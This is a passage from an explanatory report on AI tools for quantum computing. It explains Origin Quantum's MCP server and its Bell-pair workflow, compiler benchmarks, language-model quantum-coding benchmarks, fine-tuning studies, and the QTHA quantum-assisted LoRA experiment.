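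In the first demonstration, a user asked HAL to find eight resonators but gave it a frequency range that contained only four. HAL scanned the range and analysed the result. After further input from the user, it ran a second scan, then located the resonators and fitted their properties without more help. The second task was to reproduce a published experiment on whether a measurement leaves a qubit in the measured state. HAL had general laboratory documents and the journal article's description of the experiment, but had to write the pulse sequences itself. Both demonstrations show flexibility on small devices, but neither included a timed comparison with an expert or an attempt to bring up a whole processor. They are therefore weaker evidence than the Beijing study of what such an agent could do for a machine like Origin Wukong.

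## How QPanda3 Runtime MCP turns a plain-language request into a quantum job

QPanda3 Runtime MCP is for people who use quantum chips, while the calibration agents in Beijing and Chicago help the people who maintain them. It connects an ordinary AI assistant to Origin Quantum's cloud, so a user can type "make a Bell pair and measure it 1,000 times" and get the result in the same chat. A Bell pair usually means two qubits in the entangled state (|00⟩ + |11⟩)/√2. Origin Quantum has published the code and documentation, so readers can trace this request from start to finish and see which part of the work the AI does.

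### The Model Context Protocol

MCP is a common standard that saves developers from connecting every assistant to every service separately. Ten assistants and ten services could need a hundred separate connections. With MCP, they need only twenty implementations of the standard, one for each assistant and service.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduced MCP in 2024, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. In December 2025, Anthropic donated the protocol to this foundation, a part of the Linux Foundation that Anthropic set up with OpenAI and Block. According to a Model Context Protocol (2025) announcement, the existing maintainers still make the technical decisions, and MCP had 10,000 active servers and 97 million monthly downloads of its software kits. By July 2026, downloads had risen to nearly half a billion a month, according to a Model Context Protocol (2026) post.

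The Model Context Protocol (2026) documentation describes three participants. The host is the AI application, such as Claude Desktop. The server is a program that offers the functions of an outside service. The host creates a client for each server to handle the connection. Despite its name, a server can be a small program that runs on the user's own laptop, as Origin Quantum's normally does. The host starts it as a Python program, and it contacts the company's cloud over the internet.

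A server can offer tools, resources and prompts, which the Model Context Protocol guide to servers distinguishes by who controls them. The language model decides when to call a tool, a function that performs an action. The application decides when to read a resource, such as a file or a database record. The user picks a prompt, a ready-made template for a common task.

Each tool has a name, a plain-language description and a list of the inputs it accepts. The host shows these to the model. When the model writes a call to a tool, the host sends it to the right server as a structured message and adds the reply to the conversation. The protocol covers only this exchange, not how the application uses its language model.

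### Nineteen tools and four ready-made circuits

The Origin Quantum server has 19 tools, in five groups:

| Group | Number of tools | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | 3 | Log in with a key and show the current account |
| Devices | 2 | List the quantum processors and describe one of them |
| Computing | 4 | Run sampling or estimation, for one circuit or a batch |
| Circuit-observable bindings | 6 | Pair several circuits with several quantities to measure |
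| Task management | 4 | Check, fetch, cancel and list jobs |

The server also offers five resources and no prompts. One shows whether the service is running. The other four are example circuits: a single qubit in an even mixture of 0 and 1, a Bell pair, its three-qubit counterpart (a GHZ state), and a four-qubit random number generator.

A user needs an Origin Quantum account, a key for it, and Python 3.10 or later to set up the server. A script does most of the installation. Origin Quantum's instructions cover Claude Code, Claude Desktop, Cline, Cursor, Windsurf and Trae, most of which are tools for programmers. The code is open source, so anyone can check or change it.

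The key should go into the configuration file. One account tool also accepts it as an input, but then the user has to paste it into the chat, where the assistant's language model processes it like any other text. Origin Quantum's cloud tutorial tells users to treat the key like a password.

### One request, step by step

The assistant first has to turn "make a Bell pair and measure it 1,000 times" into a circuit. The server accepts circuits in OriginIR, Origin Quantum's text format, and the sampling tool's description uses this very circuit as its example. It has six lines:

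| Line of OriginIR | What it does |
|---|---|
| `QINIT 2` | Asks for two qubits |
| `CREG 2` | Asks for two ordinary bits to hold the results |
| `H q[0]` | Applies a Hadamard gate to qubit 0 |
| `CNOT q[0],q[1]` | Entangles qubit 0 with qubit 1 |
| `MEASURE q[0],c[0]` | Measures qubit 0 and stores the result in bit 0 |
| `MEASURE q[1],c[1]` | Does the same for qubit 1 and bit 1 |

Next, to find a machine for the circuit, the assistant can call the tool that lists devices, which returns each one's number, name, qubit count and whether it is working. The examples in the documentation use device "20". A user who wants the 72-qubit Origin Wukong should check the qubit count, since the company's cloud also runs the 180-qubit successor.

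The assistant then calls `sample_tool` with the circuit, the device number and 1,000 shots, which is also the default. The tool returns a task ID instead of measurements, because the job may have to wait in the queue. The assistant passes this ID to the status tool, which returns one of five states: pending, running, done, failed or cancelled. When the state is "done", the assistant passes the same ID to `get_task_results_tool`.

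If the wait is long, the user can close the chat and ask again later. Another tool lists recent jobs, which helps if the user loses the task ID. Using a task ID also suits the July 2026 version of MCP, which no longer keeps a session open between calls. The ID is an explicit handle that the model can pass back, which the Model Context Protocol post recommends for servers that have to remember something.

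The results use hexadecimal labels. `0x0` stands for 00 and `0x3` for 11, since 3 is 11 in binary. Each label comes with a count or a probability. Origin Quantum's cloud returns probabilities by default, so the assistant may have to multiply them by 1,000 to get the counts the user asked for. The assistant then writes a sentence or a small table for the user.

Ideally the 1,000 shots split about evenly between 00 and 11. The number of 00s varies from one batch to the next with a standard deviation of

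√(1000 × ½ × ½) ≈ 16,

so roughly two batches in three would have between 484 and 516. A result of 510 and 490 is therefore no sign of a fault.

A real machine also returns some 01s and 10s. Suppose both qubits had the readout fidelities from the previous section, 93.86% for a 0 and 88.72% for a 1. Even with perfect gates, the 1,000 shots would then give about 447 readings of 00, 395 of 11, and 79 each of 01 and 10. The 00s outnumber the 11s because 1s are misread more often than 0s. If the service corrects for readout errors, most of the wrong readings disappear, and those that remain come mainly from the gates. A two-qubit gate with 97% fidelity would leave about 20 wrong results in 1,000 if its errors scramble the two qubits at random.

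Origin Quantum's description of the ready-made Bell circuit doesn't account for any of this. It gives the expected results as about half 00 and half 11, "never '01' or '10'". That is true of the ideal circuit, but an assistant that takes it literally could tell a user that a normal run had failed. The random number generator's description has the same problem, since it gives each of the 16 possible outcomes a probability of 6.25%. With four qubits that all read out as above and no correction, 0000 would come up 7.6% of the time and 1111 5.1%, so the raw bits are unsuitable where fairness matters.

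### Sampling, estimation and pairing rules

Users who want an expectation value instead of counts can use the server's `estimate_tool`. It takes an observable, which is the quantity to average, and a circuit without measurements. The observable `Z0 Z1`, for example, is +1 for each shot in which the two qubits agree and −1 when they differ. For an ideal Bell pair, the average is 1. With the uncorrected readout errors above, it would fall to about 0.68.

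The user could work out the average of `Z0 Z1` from the sampled counts. Other observables need a different circuit. To measure `X0`, which describes the first qubit along another axis, the machine has to apply a Hadamard gate to that qubit just before the readout. An observable can also be a weighted sum, such as 0.5 × `Z0 Z1` − 0.3 × `X0`. Its two parts require separate runs because a single readout of the first qubit cannot give both Z and X. The estimation service handles these steps and returns one number, which is 0.5 for an ideal Bell pair because the average of `X0` is zero.

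The estimation tool has no input for the number of shots, so a user who needs an average to within, say, 0.01 is better off writing the program with Origin Quantum's Python library, which lets the user set that number.

The six binding tools are for running many such estimates at once. The user, or the assistant, first registers a list of circuits and a list of observables, and gets a binding ID. A rule then determines which circuit goes with which observable. The Origin Quantum documentation has an example with three circuits, numbered 0 to 2, and two observables, numbered 0 and 1. The product rule makes every combination:

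(0,0), (0,1), (1,0), (1,1), (2,0), (2,1).

The zip rule pairs the items of two equal-length lists one to one. If the circuit list is [0, 2] and the observable list is [1, 0], it gives only (0, 1) and (2, 0). One more call then submits all the pairs as a single job.

Origin Quantum calls this "multi-objective quantum decision making", in which each circuit is a strategy and each observable a goal. The output is a table of averages, which someone still has to interpret. In the company's own example, three circuits prepare a Bell pair, the state |11⟩ and the state |00⟩, and the observables are `Z0 Z1` and half of `X0`. The two qubits always agree in all three states, so the first observable averages 1 for every circuit, and the second averages 0. All three strategies would therefore tie, even though the circuits prepare different states. Measuring `Z0` alone would have distinguished them, with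 averages of 0, −1 and 1.

### Where the language model sits

There is no sign of a language model in the server. Its repository contains a file that defines the tools, a file that connects to Origin Quantum's cloud, and some helper functions. The language model is the user's own assistant, which runs on conventional chips, usually in its provider's data centre. The quantum chip only runs the finished circuit.

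The server also never receives the conversation. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) makes it a design principle that the full history stays with the host and servers receive only what they need. This helps privacy, since Origin Quantum gets the circuit, the device number and the shot count, but not the reason for the experiment. But it also means the company cannot check whether the circuit fits the question.

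If a user asks the assistant to confirm that two qubits are entangled, the assistant might run the Bell circuit, get about 500 each of 00 and 11, and answer yes. The circuit is valid and runs without an error message, but these counts don't prove entanglement, because two ordinary bits set to the same random value would give the same counts. To tell the difference, the assistant should also run the circuit with a Hadamard gate on each qubit before the measurement. An ideal Bell pair would again give only 00 and 11, while the two ordinary random bits, loaded into qubits, would give all four outcomes equally often.

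Choosing a bad algorithm can waste more than one job. Suppose a user wants the shortest route through seven towns, which a laptop can find instantly by trying all 5,040 orders. The usual quantum encoding uses one qubit for each combination of town and position in the route. That makes 49 qubits, so the problem nominally fits on Origin Wukong's 72. But a single layer of the standard optimisation circuit needs more than 1,000 two-qubit gates, before counting any swaps. At 97% fidelity per gate, virtually every run would contain errors. The server would still accept the circuit and return 1,000 strings of bits, some of which might look like routes.

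The best current models would probably point this out, but a weaker assistant connected to the same server might not, so the user is relying on the assistant. Language models also make mistakes in quantum code.

The server mostly saves the user clerical work. The user doesn't have to learn OriginIR or the Python library, look up device numbers, write a loop that checks the queue, or decode hexadecimal labels. This could save an afternoon for a student who wants to see a Bell pair on real hardware, but an expert with a working script saves very little and gives up some control.

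The sampling tool accepts only the circuit, the device, the number of shots and, optionally, which qubits to measure. It has no setting for the circuit optimiser or readout correction, so a user can't turn them off from the chat if the server keeps the cloud's defaults. Both default settings caused trouble for Chen and colleagues on the 180-qubit machine. The assistant also can't easily pick good qubits. Origin Quantum's Python library reports coherence times and fidelities for individual qubits, but the documentation for the server's device tool lists only the number of qubits, their connections, the native gates and whether the machine is working.

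A batch can contain at most 200 tasks, and a job can fail because the account lacks permission or computing credit, according to OriginQ's *QPanda3 0.1.0*, the manual for an early version of the software. The tool descriptions don't mention the 200-task limit, so an assistant with 300 circuits to run would probably learn of it from an error. Glama, a directory of MCP servers, notes similar omissions on its page for the Origin Quantum server. According to its review, the description of the batch estimation tool doesn't cover rate limits, authentication or error conditions. These gaps matter more than they would in an ordinary manual because the descriptions may be the only information the model has about the tools.

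Because a model can call tools without being told to, an assistant stuck on a problem could submit job after job and use up the account's credit. MCP's guidelines suggest that applications show a dialog asking the user to approve individual calls. Leaving that dialog on is sensible for a tool that spends money on a real machine.

### QPanda3 and its speed

Origin Quantum's customers use the QPanda3 framework to write circuits in Python, compile them for a particular chip and submit them. According to Zou, Fang and colleagues (2025) in *QPanda3*, the compiler assigns a circuit's qubits to physical ones by first looking for a part of the chip whose connections match the circuit exactly. It uses calibration data to favour regions with better gates only if it finds no match in the time allowed. Any two neighbouring qubits match a Bell circuit exactly, so if the cloud service works as the paper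 describes, it could run the circuit on a mediocre pair while better ones go unused.

Zou and colleagues compared QPanda3 with Qiskit, IBM's widely used framework, on a set of tests called Benchpress. How much faster QPanda3 compiled depended on how the target chip connects its qubits:

| Layout of the chip | Average speed-up over Qiskit | Largest speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Every qubit connected to every other | 7.03× | 123× |
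| Square grid | 15.87× | 597× |
| Heavy hexagon | 12.45× | 314× |
| Line | 7.43× | 374× |

The square grid is closest to Origin Wukong's layout. The record of 597 comes from a single circuit that prepares a 118-qubit state, so the averages are a better guide.

The developers reported these figures themselves. Most of the paper's authors work at Origin Quantum, and Guo Guoping, the company's chairman, is one of the three corresponding authors. Even so, averages of 7 to 16 are large enough that an advantage would remain if some choices in the set-up were favourable. But they measure how quickly the compiler finishes. On a chip with 3% error per two-qubit gate, the number of gates in the compiled circuit matters far more, so a slow compiler that saves ten gates would be better.

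According to the paper, speed matters because some programs switch between a conventional computer and a quantum one thousands of times, such as those that train a variational quantum circuit. In these programs, compiling and sending circuits can take longer than running them on the chip. To shorten that time, the company also developed a binary format, OriginBIS. In the team's tests, the software wrote OriginBIS about 19 times as fast as OriginIR and 87 times as fast as OpenQASM 2.0, a common text format from IBM. The OriginBIS files were about 3.5 times smaller than the OriginIR files.

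Little of this helps someone who asks an assistant for a Bell pair. The circuit is six lines long and compiles almost instantly either way, so the user mostly waits for the queue and the language model. The assistant also writes OriginIR, one of the plain-text formats that Zou and colleagues criticise as wordy and slow to process, although readable text is an advantage for a language model.

### Similar services from IBM, SpinQ and others

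IBM had a comparable server before April 2026. A copy of the Qiskit repository from November 2025 lists job submission and device queries among its tools. The Qiskit package for running jobs offers sampling, expectation values and job management, much like Origin Quantum's. Unlike Origin Quantum's tools, it also gives the assistant calibration data and can search for the best chain of qubits for a circuit. IBM's *Qiskit MCP Servers* describes further servers for the company's coding assistant, its circuit compiler and its documentation, the last of which lets an assistant look up a command instead of guessing it.

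Origin Quantum was also not the first Chinese company to do this. Glama's *SpinQit MCP Tools* describes a tool from SpinQ, another Chinese maker of quantum computers, that lets an assistant in Cursor or VS Code write a two-qubit circuit, submit it to SpinQ's cloud and show the result. The installation guide was online by February 2026. SpinQ's tool seems to do little more than submit circuits, so Origin Quantum's offers more. Still, SpinQ's tool weakens the April announcement's claim that China's own quantum computing power had joined the AI ecosystem for the first time, unless that claim depends mainly on the announcement's word "systematically".

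Other companies have built servers that work with several makers' machines. CODA MCP, from the start-up Conductor Quantum, gives assistants access to hardware from IBM, AQT, IQM, IonQ and Rigetti, according to Quantum Computing Report. It can also simulate a circuit before running it and translate it between programming frameworks. People who would rather write code can reach Origin Quantum's machines through qBraid, a platform that connects to many quantum computers. They cannot cancel a job on those machines through qBraid, but Origin Quantum's MCP server has a tool for that.

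UnitaryLab 2.0, which the Shanghai company Youshu Quantum presented on 15 May 2026, is meant to do more than any of these. A user describes a mathematical or engineering problem, and AI agents choose the algorithm, allocate the computing resources, run the job and draw the results, according to Kong (2026), in *Chinese AI lets everyday users command quantum computing with natural language*. City News Service reported that users of the earlier version did not have to write code but had to enter the parameters of their problem themselves.

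Origin Quantum's server leaves the hard part, choosing the algorithm, to the user's assistant, so a platform that did this reliably would be a real advance. Kong's article gives the company's description but no test results. The company's claim to have the world's first "agent-driven" quantum platform also depends heavily on what counts as agent-driven, because assistants could already plan and submit quantum jobs through IBM's server half a year earlier.

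The April launch gave Origin Quantum's customers a new, official way to use the company's machines from an AI assistant, with free code and a fairly complete set of functions. It was a sensible step to catch up with the wider field.

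## Origin Brain and how well language models handle quantum computing

Origin Brain, the other tool in the April 2026 launch, answers questions about quantum computing for users of Origin Quantum's cloud platform. According to the English version of the announcement, which the World Internet Conference published, it offers them "efficient and accurate" knowledge services.

Accuracy matters most because a beginner can't easily tell a wrong answer from a right one. Origin Quantum does not appear to have published Origin Brain's size, training data, test results, or the existing model it builds on, if there is one. An outsider would also need to know how recent its documents are and whether it can run code. The most useful fact would be how much better it does than its base model on questions that were in neither model's training data. The company's English home page, *Quantum Computing for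 Real-World Workloads*, did not name Origin Brain in its product overview in early December 2026, so the company doesn't seem to be promoting it much to foreign customers.

A Chinese competitor, 国光量超, has disclosed a little more about Xenomi, its family of models for quantum research. Guangming Online's *国光量超发布玄幂大模型* (2026) reports that the company started from an open-source model, trained it on its own data, and offers several sizes that customers can run on their own computers. The article says Xenomi did better than mainstream open models but gives no scores. It also describes a "quantum decision layer" for choices such as whether to search a database or the web. The layer turns each choice into a small optimisation problem and solves it with a method inspired by quantum annealing, which reportedly cut the wait for short decisions by 95%. Most of that saving probably comes from the model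 not writing a long explanation first, and an ordinary program could pick from a short list just as quickly.

### Fine-tuning and retrieval

Developers usually build a specialist model by fine-tuning an existing one on text from the field, by adding retrieval, or by doing both. Retrieval leaves the model unchanged and gives it a collection of documents to draw on. Software cuts the documents into passages and converts each into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. It converts the user's question the same way, finds the passages with the most similar lists, and gives them to the model with the question.

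Fine-tuning can help a weak model. In *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Quantum Reasoning*, Ip, Myers and colleagues (2026) report that further training raised the success rate of IBM's 20-billion-parameter Granite model on a Qiskit programming test from 20.79% to 46.53%. The training used 88 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of Qiskit material, as well as practice questions. *Code-level quantum circuit generation based on large language models* reports high accuracy after fine-tuning on only a small dataset.

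But a fine-tuned model's knowledge stops at its last training run, so it keeps recommending old commands after the software changes. Narrow training can also erase other skills, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. When Ip and colleagues trained a model only on circuits, its answers became nearly identical from one attempt to the next. For a later experiment, they had to restart from the original model and mix in mathematics and programming problems.

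Retrieval makes updating easy, since someone only has to replace a document. It fails when the search returns the wrong passage, when the answer is spread over several passages, or when the passage is misleading. For example, Origin Quantum's description of its ready-made Bell circuit would mislead a student who asks why a real chip sometimes gives 01.

Earlier comparisons of the two methods mostly used small models. According to Ip and colleagues, PennyCoder, a fine-tuned model with 8 billion parameters, beat both its base model and a retrieval system at writing code for PennyLane, another quantum framework. In a different study, asking a model to reason step by step helped more than retrieval did. Retrieval may still help a strong model, which can make better use of a long manual.

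### Explaining quantum computing

The most relevant test for teaching is *Quantum-Audit* (February 2026). It tested 26 models on 2,000 multiple-choice questions, 350 open-ended questions and 350 questions with a false premise, across seven areas of quantum computing. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 84% overall. The 43 experts and practitioners who also took part scored between 23% and 86%, with an expert average of 74.6%.

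The leading models scored over 92% on basic concepts and under 75% on quantum security, where the questions drew on recent research into attacks. Models scored 10 to 15 percentage points lower on questions written by experts than on questions a language model extracted from texts. This is a reason to distrust any test that a company generates automatically from its own documents. On open-ended questions, GPT-5.2 Pro scored 81.4% and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 79.7%.

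The models did worst on questions with false premises, and none got more than 65% of them right. Such a question might ask how to store all 2⁷² amplitudes that Origin Wukong outputs after a measurement, when it outputs only 72 bits. Beginners are the most likely to ask questions like this, and they make up much of the audience for a tool that is supposed to lower the barriers to learning. The models in *Quantum-Audit* are now several releases old, and their successors probably do better. But a high score on ordinary questions would not show that Origin Brain corrects its users' false premises.

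*QuantumBench* (2025) covers quantum science more broadly, with about 800 questions in nine areas. Each question has eight possible answers, so random guessing would score about 12.5%. The paper also examines whether models' scores change with the question format, which matters because a student asking a model a question doesn't give it a list of answers to choose from.

### Writing circuits that run

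Code is easier to grade than an explanation because running it shows whether it works. *Programming Quantum Computers with Large Language Models* (Henderson, Henderson and colleagues, 2024) reported that GPT-4 wrote a correct Bell-pair program for a simulator in five out of five attempts. Every version for IBM's hardware failed because GPT-4 kept using an obsolete command to connect to the machine.

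Current models are far better. *Benchmarking the Quantum Leap* (2026), an audit from October, compares general models with four specialists on four suites of programming tasks. A grader runs each program to check whether it works. Three of the specialists are models tuned for Qiskit, and the fourth, Quantum RAG, uses retrieval. The table shows the share of tasks that selected models solved on the first attempt.

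| Model | Suite 1 | Suite 2 | Suite 3 | Suite 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 98.7% | 63.8% | 54.5% | 84.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.6% | 58.1% | 57.3% | 83.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 70.7% | 56.0% | 60.0% | 84.6% |
| GPT-5 | 46.5% | 24.1% | 58.6% | 81.0% |
| Mistral-Qiskit | 67.2% | 23.4% | 25.9% | 79.8% |
| Qwen-Qiskit | 53.8% | 22.3% | 27.7% | 74.5% |
| Granite-Qiskit | 20.5% | 11.4% | 10.5% | 31.3% |
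| Quantum RAG | 41.3% | 8.5% | – | 42.1% |

All three 2026 general models beat every specialist on every suite. The specialists used to compete better with general models. Mistral-Qiskit is well ahead of the older GPT-5 on the first suite and about level with it on the second. GPT-6 Astra solves more than two and a half times as many tasks as Mistral-Qiskit on the second suite.

The scores for repeated attempts suggest that some of the remaining failures have little to do with quantum computing. With five attempts per task, Claude Fable 5.1 rises only from 70.7% to 70.9% on the first suite. If its failures were random, five attempts would almost always include a success, so it must be failing the same tasks each time. Seven of the eleven systems in the full comparison, including three of the four specialists, also score between 69.5% and 72.2% after five attempts, while GPT-6 Astra and Gemini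 3.1 Pro reach about 98%. Seven such different systems are unlikely to have the same ability, so a block of tasks probably depends on one detail that most of them get wrong, such as a changed command or a format that the grader requires.

The fourth suite has a similar ceiling. Even with five attempts, no system scores above 85.5%, and six score either 84.6% or 85.5%. Some of the unsolved tasks may be faulty. The third suite is probably small. Its scores fit a set of 44 tasks, which would make Claude Fable 5.1's 5.5-point lead over GPT-6 Astra a difference of two or three tasks. The figures are good evidence that general models have overtaken these specialists, but they don't reliably show how the general models rank against one another.

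Giving the model the error message can often help more than asking for another attempt. Ip and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which reports from a simulator raised the pass rate of OpenAI's o3 from 65.5% to about 78%. If an assistant connected to Origin Quantum's job-submission server also has access to a simulator, it could test a small circuit there before spending the user's credit on the real chip.

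### Training a model to follow a circuit gate by gate

Working code doesn't prove that a model understands what the qubits are doing, because the model may have seen a similar program in training. An earlier model, GroverGPT+, analysed circuits for a well-known search algorithm almost perfectly, but it could read the answer from labelled blocks in the circuits. In a June 2026 study, Ip and colleagues therefore used random circuits and trained a model to predict the probability of each measurement result.

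The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on worked examples that list all the amplitudes after every gate. In one short single-qubit example, an X gate flips |0⟩ to |1⟩, a Hadamard gate turns that into (|0⟩ − |1⟩)/√2, a second Hadamard restores |1⟩, and a Z gate changes only the sign. Measuring the qubit then gives 1 with certainty. The training circuits had one to five qubits and up to 50 gates. One set used only fixed gates like these, and the other added rotations by various angles.

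A second version of the model first learned from 50,000 circuits, 50,000 mathematics problems and 50,000 programming problems. It then practised by trial and error and received a reward whenever its predicted probabilities were close enough to the true ones. The measure of closeness was the total variation distance,

TVD = ½ Σ |p_predicted − p_true|,

where the sum runs over all possible measurement results. If the true probabilities are 75% and 25% and the model predicts 50% for each, the distance is 0.25. The reward required at most 0.01 for circuits with fixed gates and 0.05 for those with rotations.

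The comparison included the untrained Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-120B, an open model with about 120 billion parameters. The scores below show how well each model identified the most probable measurement results, up to 15 per circuit. A score of 1 means the model listed all of them and nothing else.

| Model | Fixed gates, 1–5 qubits | Fixed gates, 6–7 qubits | With rotations, 1–5 qubits | With rotations, 6–7 qubits |
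|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples only | 0.988 | 0.000 | 0.952 | 0.084 |
| Mixed training, then rewards | 0.967 | 0.045 | 0.918 | 0.265 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 0.616 | 0.476 | 0.724 | 0.428 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.729 | 0.721 | 0.293 | 0.549 |

On circuits of the size they had trained on, both small models easily beat one about fifteen times as large. They also handled longer circuits of 51 to 70 gates. But on six and seven qubits, more than they had trained on, both did worse than the untrained model they had started from. A six-qubit state has 64 amplitudes, but in an example that Ip and colleagues examined, both models wrote only 32, as they had learned to do for five qubits. The claim in the paper's summary that both training methods significantly outperformed the baselines is therefore true only up to five qubits.

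The large model's poor result on circuits with rotations is partly due to the limit on answer length. Ip and colleagues allowed 32,768 tokens per answer, and GPT-OSS-120B used 32,218 on average on the smaller of these circuits, so it must often have reached the limit before answering. The model trained only on worked examples used about 3,900. The scores therefore depend on brevity as well as correct reasoning. The comparison also includes none of the leading commercial models of 2026.

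Ip and colleagues also trained a model on the same circuits without the worked steps. On circuits with rotations and up to five qubits, it still identified most of the possible measurement results, with a score of 0.895, but it estimated their probabilities much less accurately. Its average distance from the true probabilities was 0.409, compared with 0.030 for the model trained with the steps.

They hope this kind of training will strengthen quantum reasoning in general, much as practice at tracing programs has improved other models' code. However, their tests cover only simulation, and a language model is the wrong tool for that. Writing out the state of 20 qubits would take about a million amplitudes after every gate, while an ordinary simulator on a laptop handles such a circuit easily. An assistant for students would do better to run the simulator and explain its output.

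### General models that can read the manual

A specialist model may still have some advantages. Origin Quantum's own software is much less common than Qiskit, so general models have probably seen fewer examples of it, and their results on Qiskit tasks may overstate how well they handle it. *QuanBench+* (2026) tests code generation in several quantum frameworks, which is the right approach because success in one doesn't guarantee success in another. Even the order of the bits can differ. If a program flips qubit 0 of a pair, Qiskit writes the result as 01, whereas textbooks usually write 10. In the study by Ip and colleagues, GPT-OSS-120B followed Qiskit's convention and Qwen3-8B followed the textbooks'. A user who confused the two conventions would read the results backwards.

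A general model can find such conventions in a manual, though. Origin Quantum publishes its documentation, and OriginIR is simple enough that a few pages of examples could cover most of what a beginner needs. Fine-tuning a weaker model on the same pages would probably give worse answers. Fine-tuning would make more sense if the model had to be small and cheap, or if customers had to keep their questions on their own computers, which is a selling point of Xenomi. Origin Brain runs on Origin Quantum's cloud, so it does not offer that privacy.

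Origin Quantum has unpublished knowledge that other developers lack: customers' support questions, common error messages, and known faults in its compiler. A model with access to these could warn users that the circuit optimiser sometimes produces wrong circuits, a problem Chen and colleagues had to discover for themselves on the 180-qubit machine. Retrieval would suit this information better than fine-tuning, because the information changes whenever engineers fix something. The company could also offer it through a documentation server like IBM's, so that people who already use a stronger general model could get it without switching to Origin Brain.

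## The experiment that put a quantum circuit inside a language model

On 7 April 2025, a year before the two tools launched, Origin Quantum and its partners announced that they had fine-tuned a billion-parameter language model on Origin Wukong. *Quantum-Enhanced LLM Efficient Fine Tuning* (Kong, Li and colleagues, 2025), whose 13 authors include Guo Guoping, gives the technical account. Its method, Quantum Tensor Hybrid Adaptation (QTHA), modifies LoRA (Low-Rank Adaptation), the standard way to fine-tune a large model with less computation.

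### LoRA in numbers

Inside a language model, each piece of text becomes a list of numbers, and every layer multiplies that list by large tables of weights, called matrices. Full fine-tuning adjusts all of these weights. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed leaving each original matrix W₀ as it is and training only a correction, which is the product of two thin matrices:

h = W₀x + BAx.

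Here x is the input and h is the output. If W₀ has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns, where r is the rank. At rank 4, A reduces the input to four numbers, and B computes the correction from them. Together, A and B have r(d + k) entries, far fewer than the d × k entries of W₀. B starts as all zeros, so the model at first behaves exactly as it did before.

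For comparison with QTHA, Kong and colleagues trained a LoRA version with 1.26 million adjustable parameters. This is what rank 4 gives for the query and value matrices of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The query matrix helps the model find relevant earlier words, and the value matrix determines what information it takes from them. Such a model has 28 layers. Its query matrix turns 3,584 numbers into 3,584 others, and its value matrix turns 3,584 numbers into 512. The total is

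28 × 4 × [(3,584 + 3,584) + (3,584 + 512)] = 1,261,568,

or about 0.02% of the model's weights.

Hu and colleagues had used the same settings, rank 4 on the query and value matrices, on the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. This shrank the file saved for each new task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. After training, the developer can add BA to W₀ and store the sum as a single matrix, so the fine-tuned model runs as fast as the original.

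Kong and colleagues argue that a low rank limits what the model can learn on complicated tasks, and that a quantum circuit can overcome this limit. The limit exists because four numbers can't represent every possible correction, but it may not matter much in practice. Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two was enough for GPT-3, where a full matrix can have a rank of 12,288.

### How QTHA is built

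QTHA replaces LoRA's two thin matrices with a tensor network and a small quantum circuit. The tensor network is conventional and stores a large matrix as a chain of small blocks, which physicists call a matrix product operator. For example, 64 input numbers can be arranged in an 8 by 8 grid and passed through one 8 by 8 block that mixes the rows and another that mixes the columns. Together the two blocks act as one 64 by 64 matrix, but they contain only 128 entries (64 + 64) instead of the usual 4,096.

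Not every 64 by 64 matrix has this form. To cover more of them, the blocks can pass extra information along the chain, and the amount they pass is the bond dimension D. The general formula for the number of parameters is

N = Σ iₖ jₖ Dₖ₋₁ Dₖ,

where block k turns iₖ values into jₖ values and has bonds of size Dₖ₋₁ and Dₖ to its neighbours. The bonds at the two ends of the chain have size 1. For example, three 4 by 4 blocks with bonds of size 2 between them have 32 + 64 + 32 parameters, which is again 128.

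A LoRA correction with 128 parameters for the same matrix would have rank 1, because each of its two thin matrices needs 64 entries. The two 8 by 8 blocks can produce a matrix of full rank, 64. A conventional tensor network can therefore exceed LoRA's rank limit without a quantum circuit, so the circuit has to offer some other advantage to justify its use.

The circuit encodes its input numbers as angles by which RY gates rotate the qubits. Further RY gates rotate them by trainable angles. CRZ gates connect the qubits by shifting the phase of one qubit if another is 1. The circuit outputs each qubit's Pauli-Z expectation value, which is the average measurement result when a 0 counts as +1 and a 1 as −1.

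A two-qubit example shows what such a circuit computes. RY gates load the inputs x₁ and x₂, one into each qubit. A CRZ gate with angle φ then links the first qubit to the second, and an RY gate turns the second by θ. The average reading of the second qubit is

⟨Z₂⟩ = cos x₂ cos θ − sin x₂ sin θ [cos²(x₁/2) + sin²(x₁/2) cos φ].

If φ is zero, this is cos(x₂ + θ), and the first input has no effect. If φ is 180° and both x₂ and θ are 90°, the second qubit's result is −cos x₁, which depends only on the first input. Training adjusts φ and θ to change how the two inputs combine. LoRA's correction cannot combine inputs this way because it only adds up weighted inputs. An ordinary neural network can, and for two qubits a pocket calculator gives the same answer as the chip.

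QTHA finally adds the outputs of the circuit and the conventional network, each with its own weight. In outline,

y = a · y(quantum) + b · y(classical).

If a is close to zero, the quantum circuit hardly affects the model, so the value of a would be one of the most informative numbers to publish.

Because the circuit's response is curved, no fixed matrix can reproduce it, so developers can't fold QTHA into W₀ as they can with LoRA. The model has to evaluate the circuit again whenever it processes new text, either on a simulator or by sending jobs to a quantum computer.

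### What ran on Origin Wukong

To use the real machine, the software converts each circuit into OriginIR and sends it to the cloud service. The number of circuits for one batch of data is

T = B × Q,

where B is the batch size and Q the number of qubits. A batch of 32 with eight qubits would need 256 circuits. This matches the press reports that a single batch "can generate hundreds of quantum tasks", but that number says little about the machine's power. The formula arises because the software creates a separate circuit for each quantity it measures. For plain Z readings this is wasteful, since one set of shots already contains a reading of every qubit.

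The press reports also describe these tasks as running in parallel. According to Kong and colleagues, the software divides the circuits into groups and submits the groups one after another, then checks the cloud until all the results have arrived.

The revised paper, from late April 2025, doesn't give the number of qubits or shots. Without these numbers, an outsider can't repeat the hardware run or work out how much its results should scatter. It is also unclear from the formula what counts as one item in a batch. A language model applies its matrices to every word or piece of a word, in every layer. If each of these needed its own circuit evaluation, a reply of 100 pieces in a model with 56 adapted matrices would need 5,600 evaluations, before multiplying by the number of qubits.

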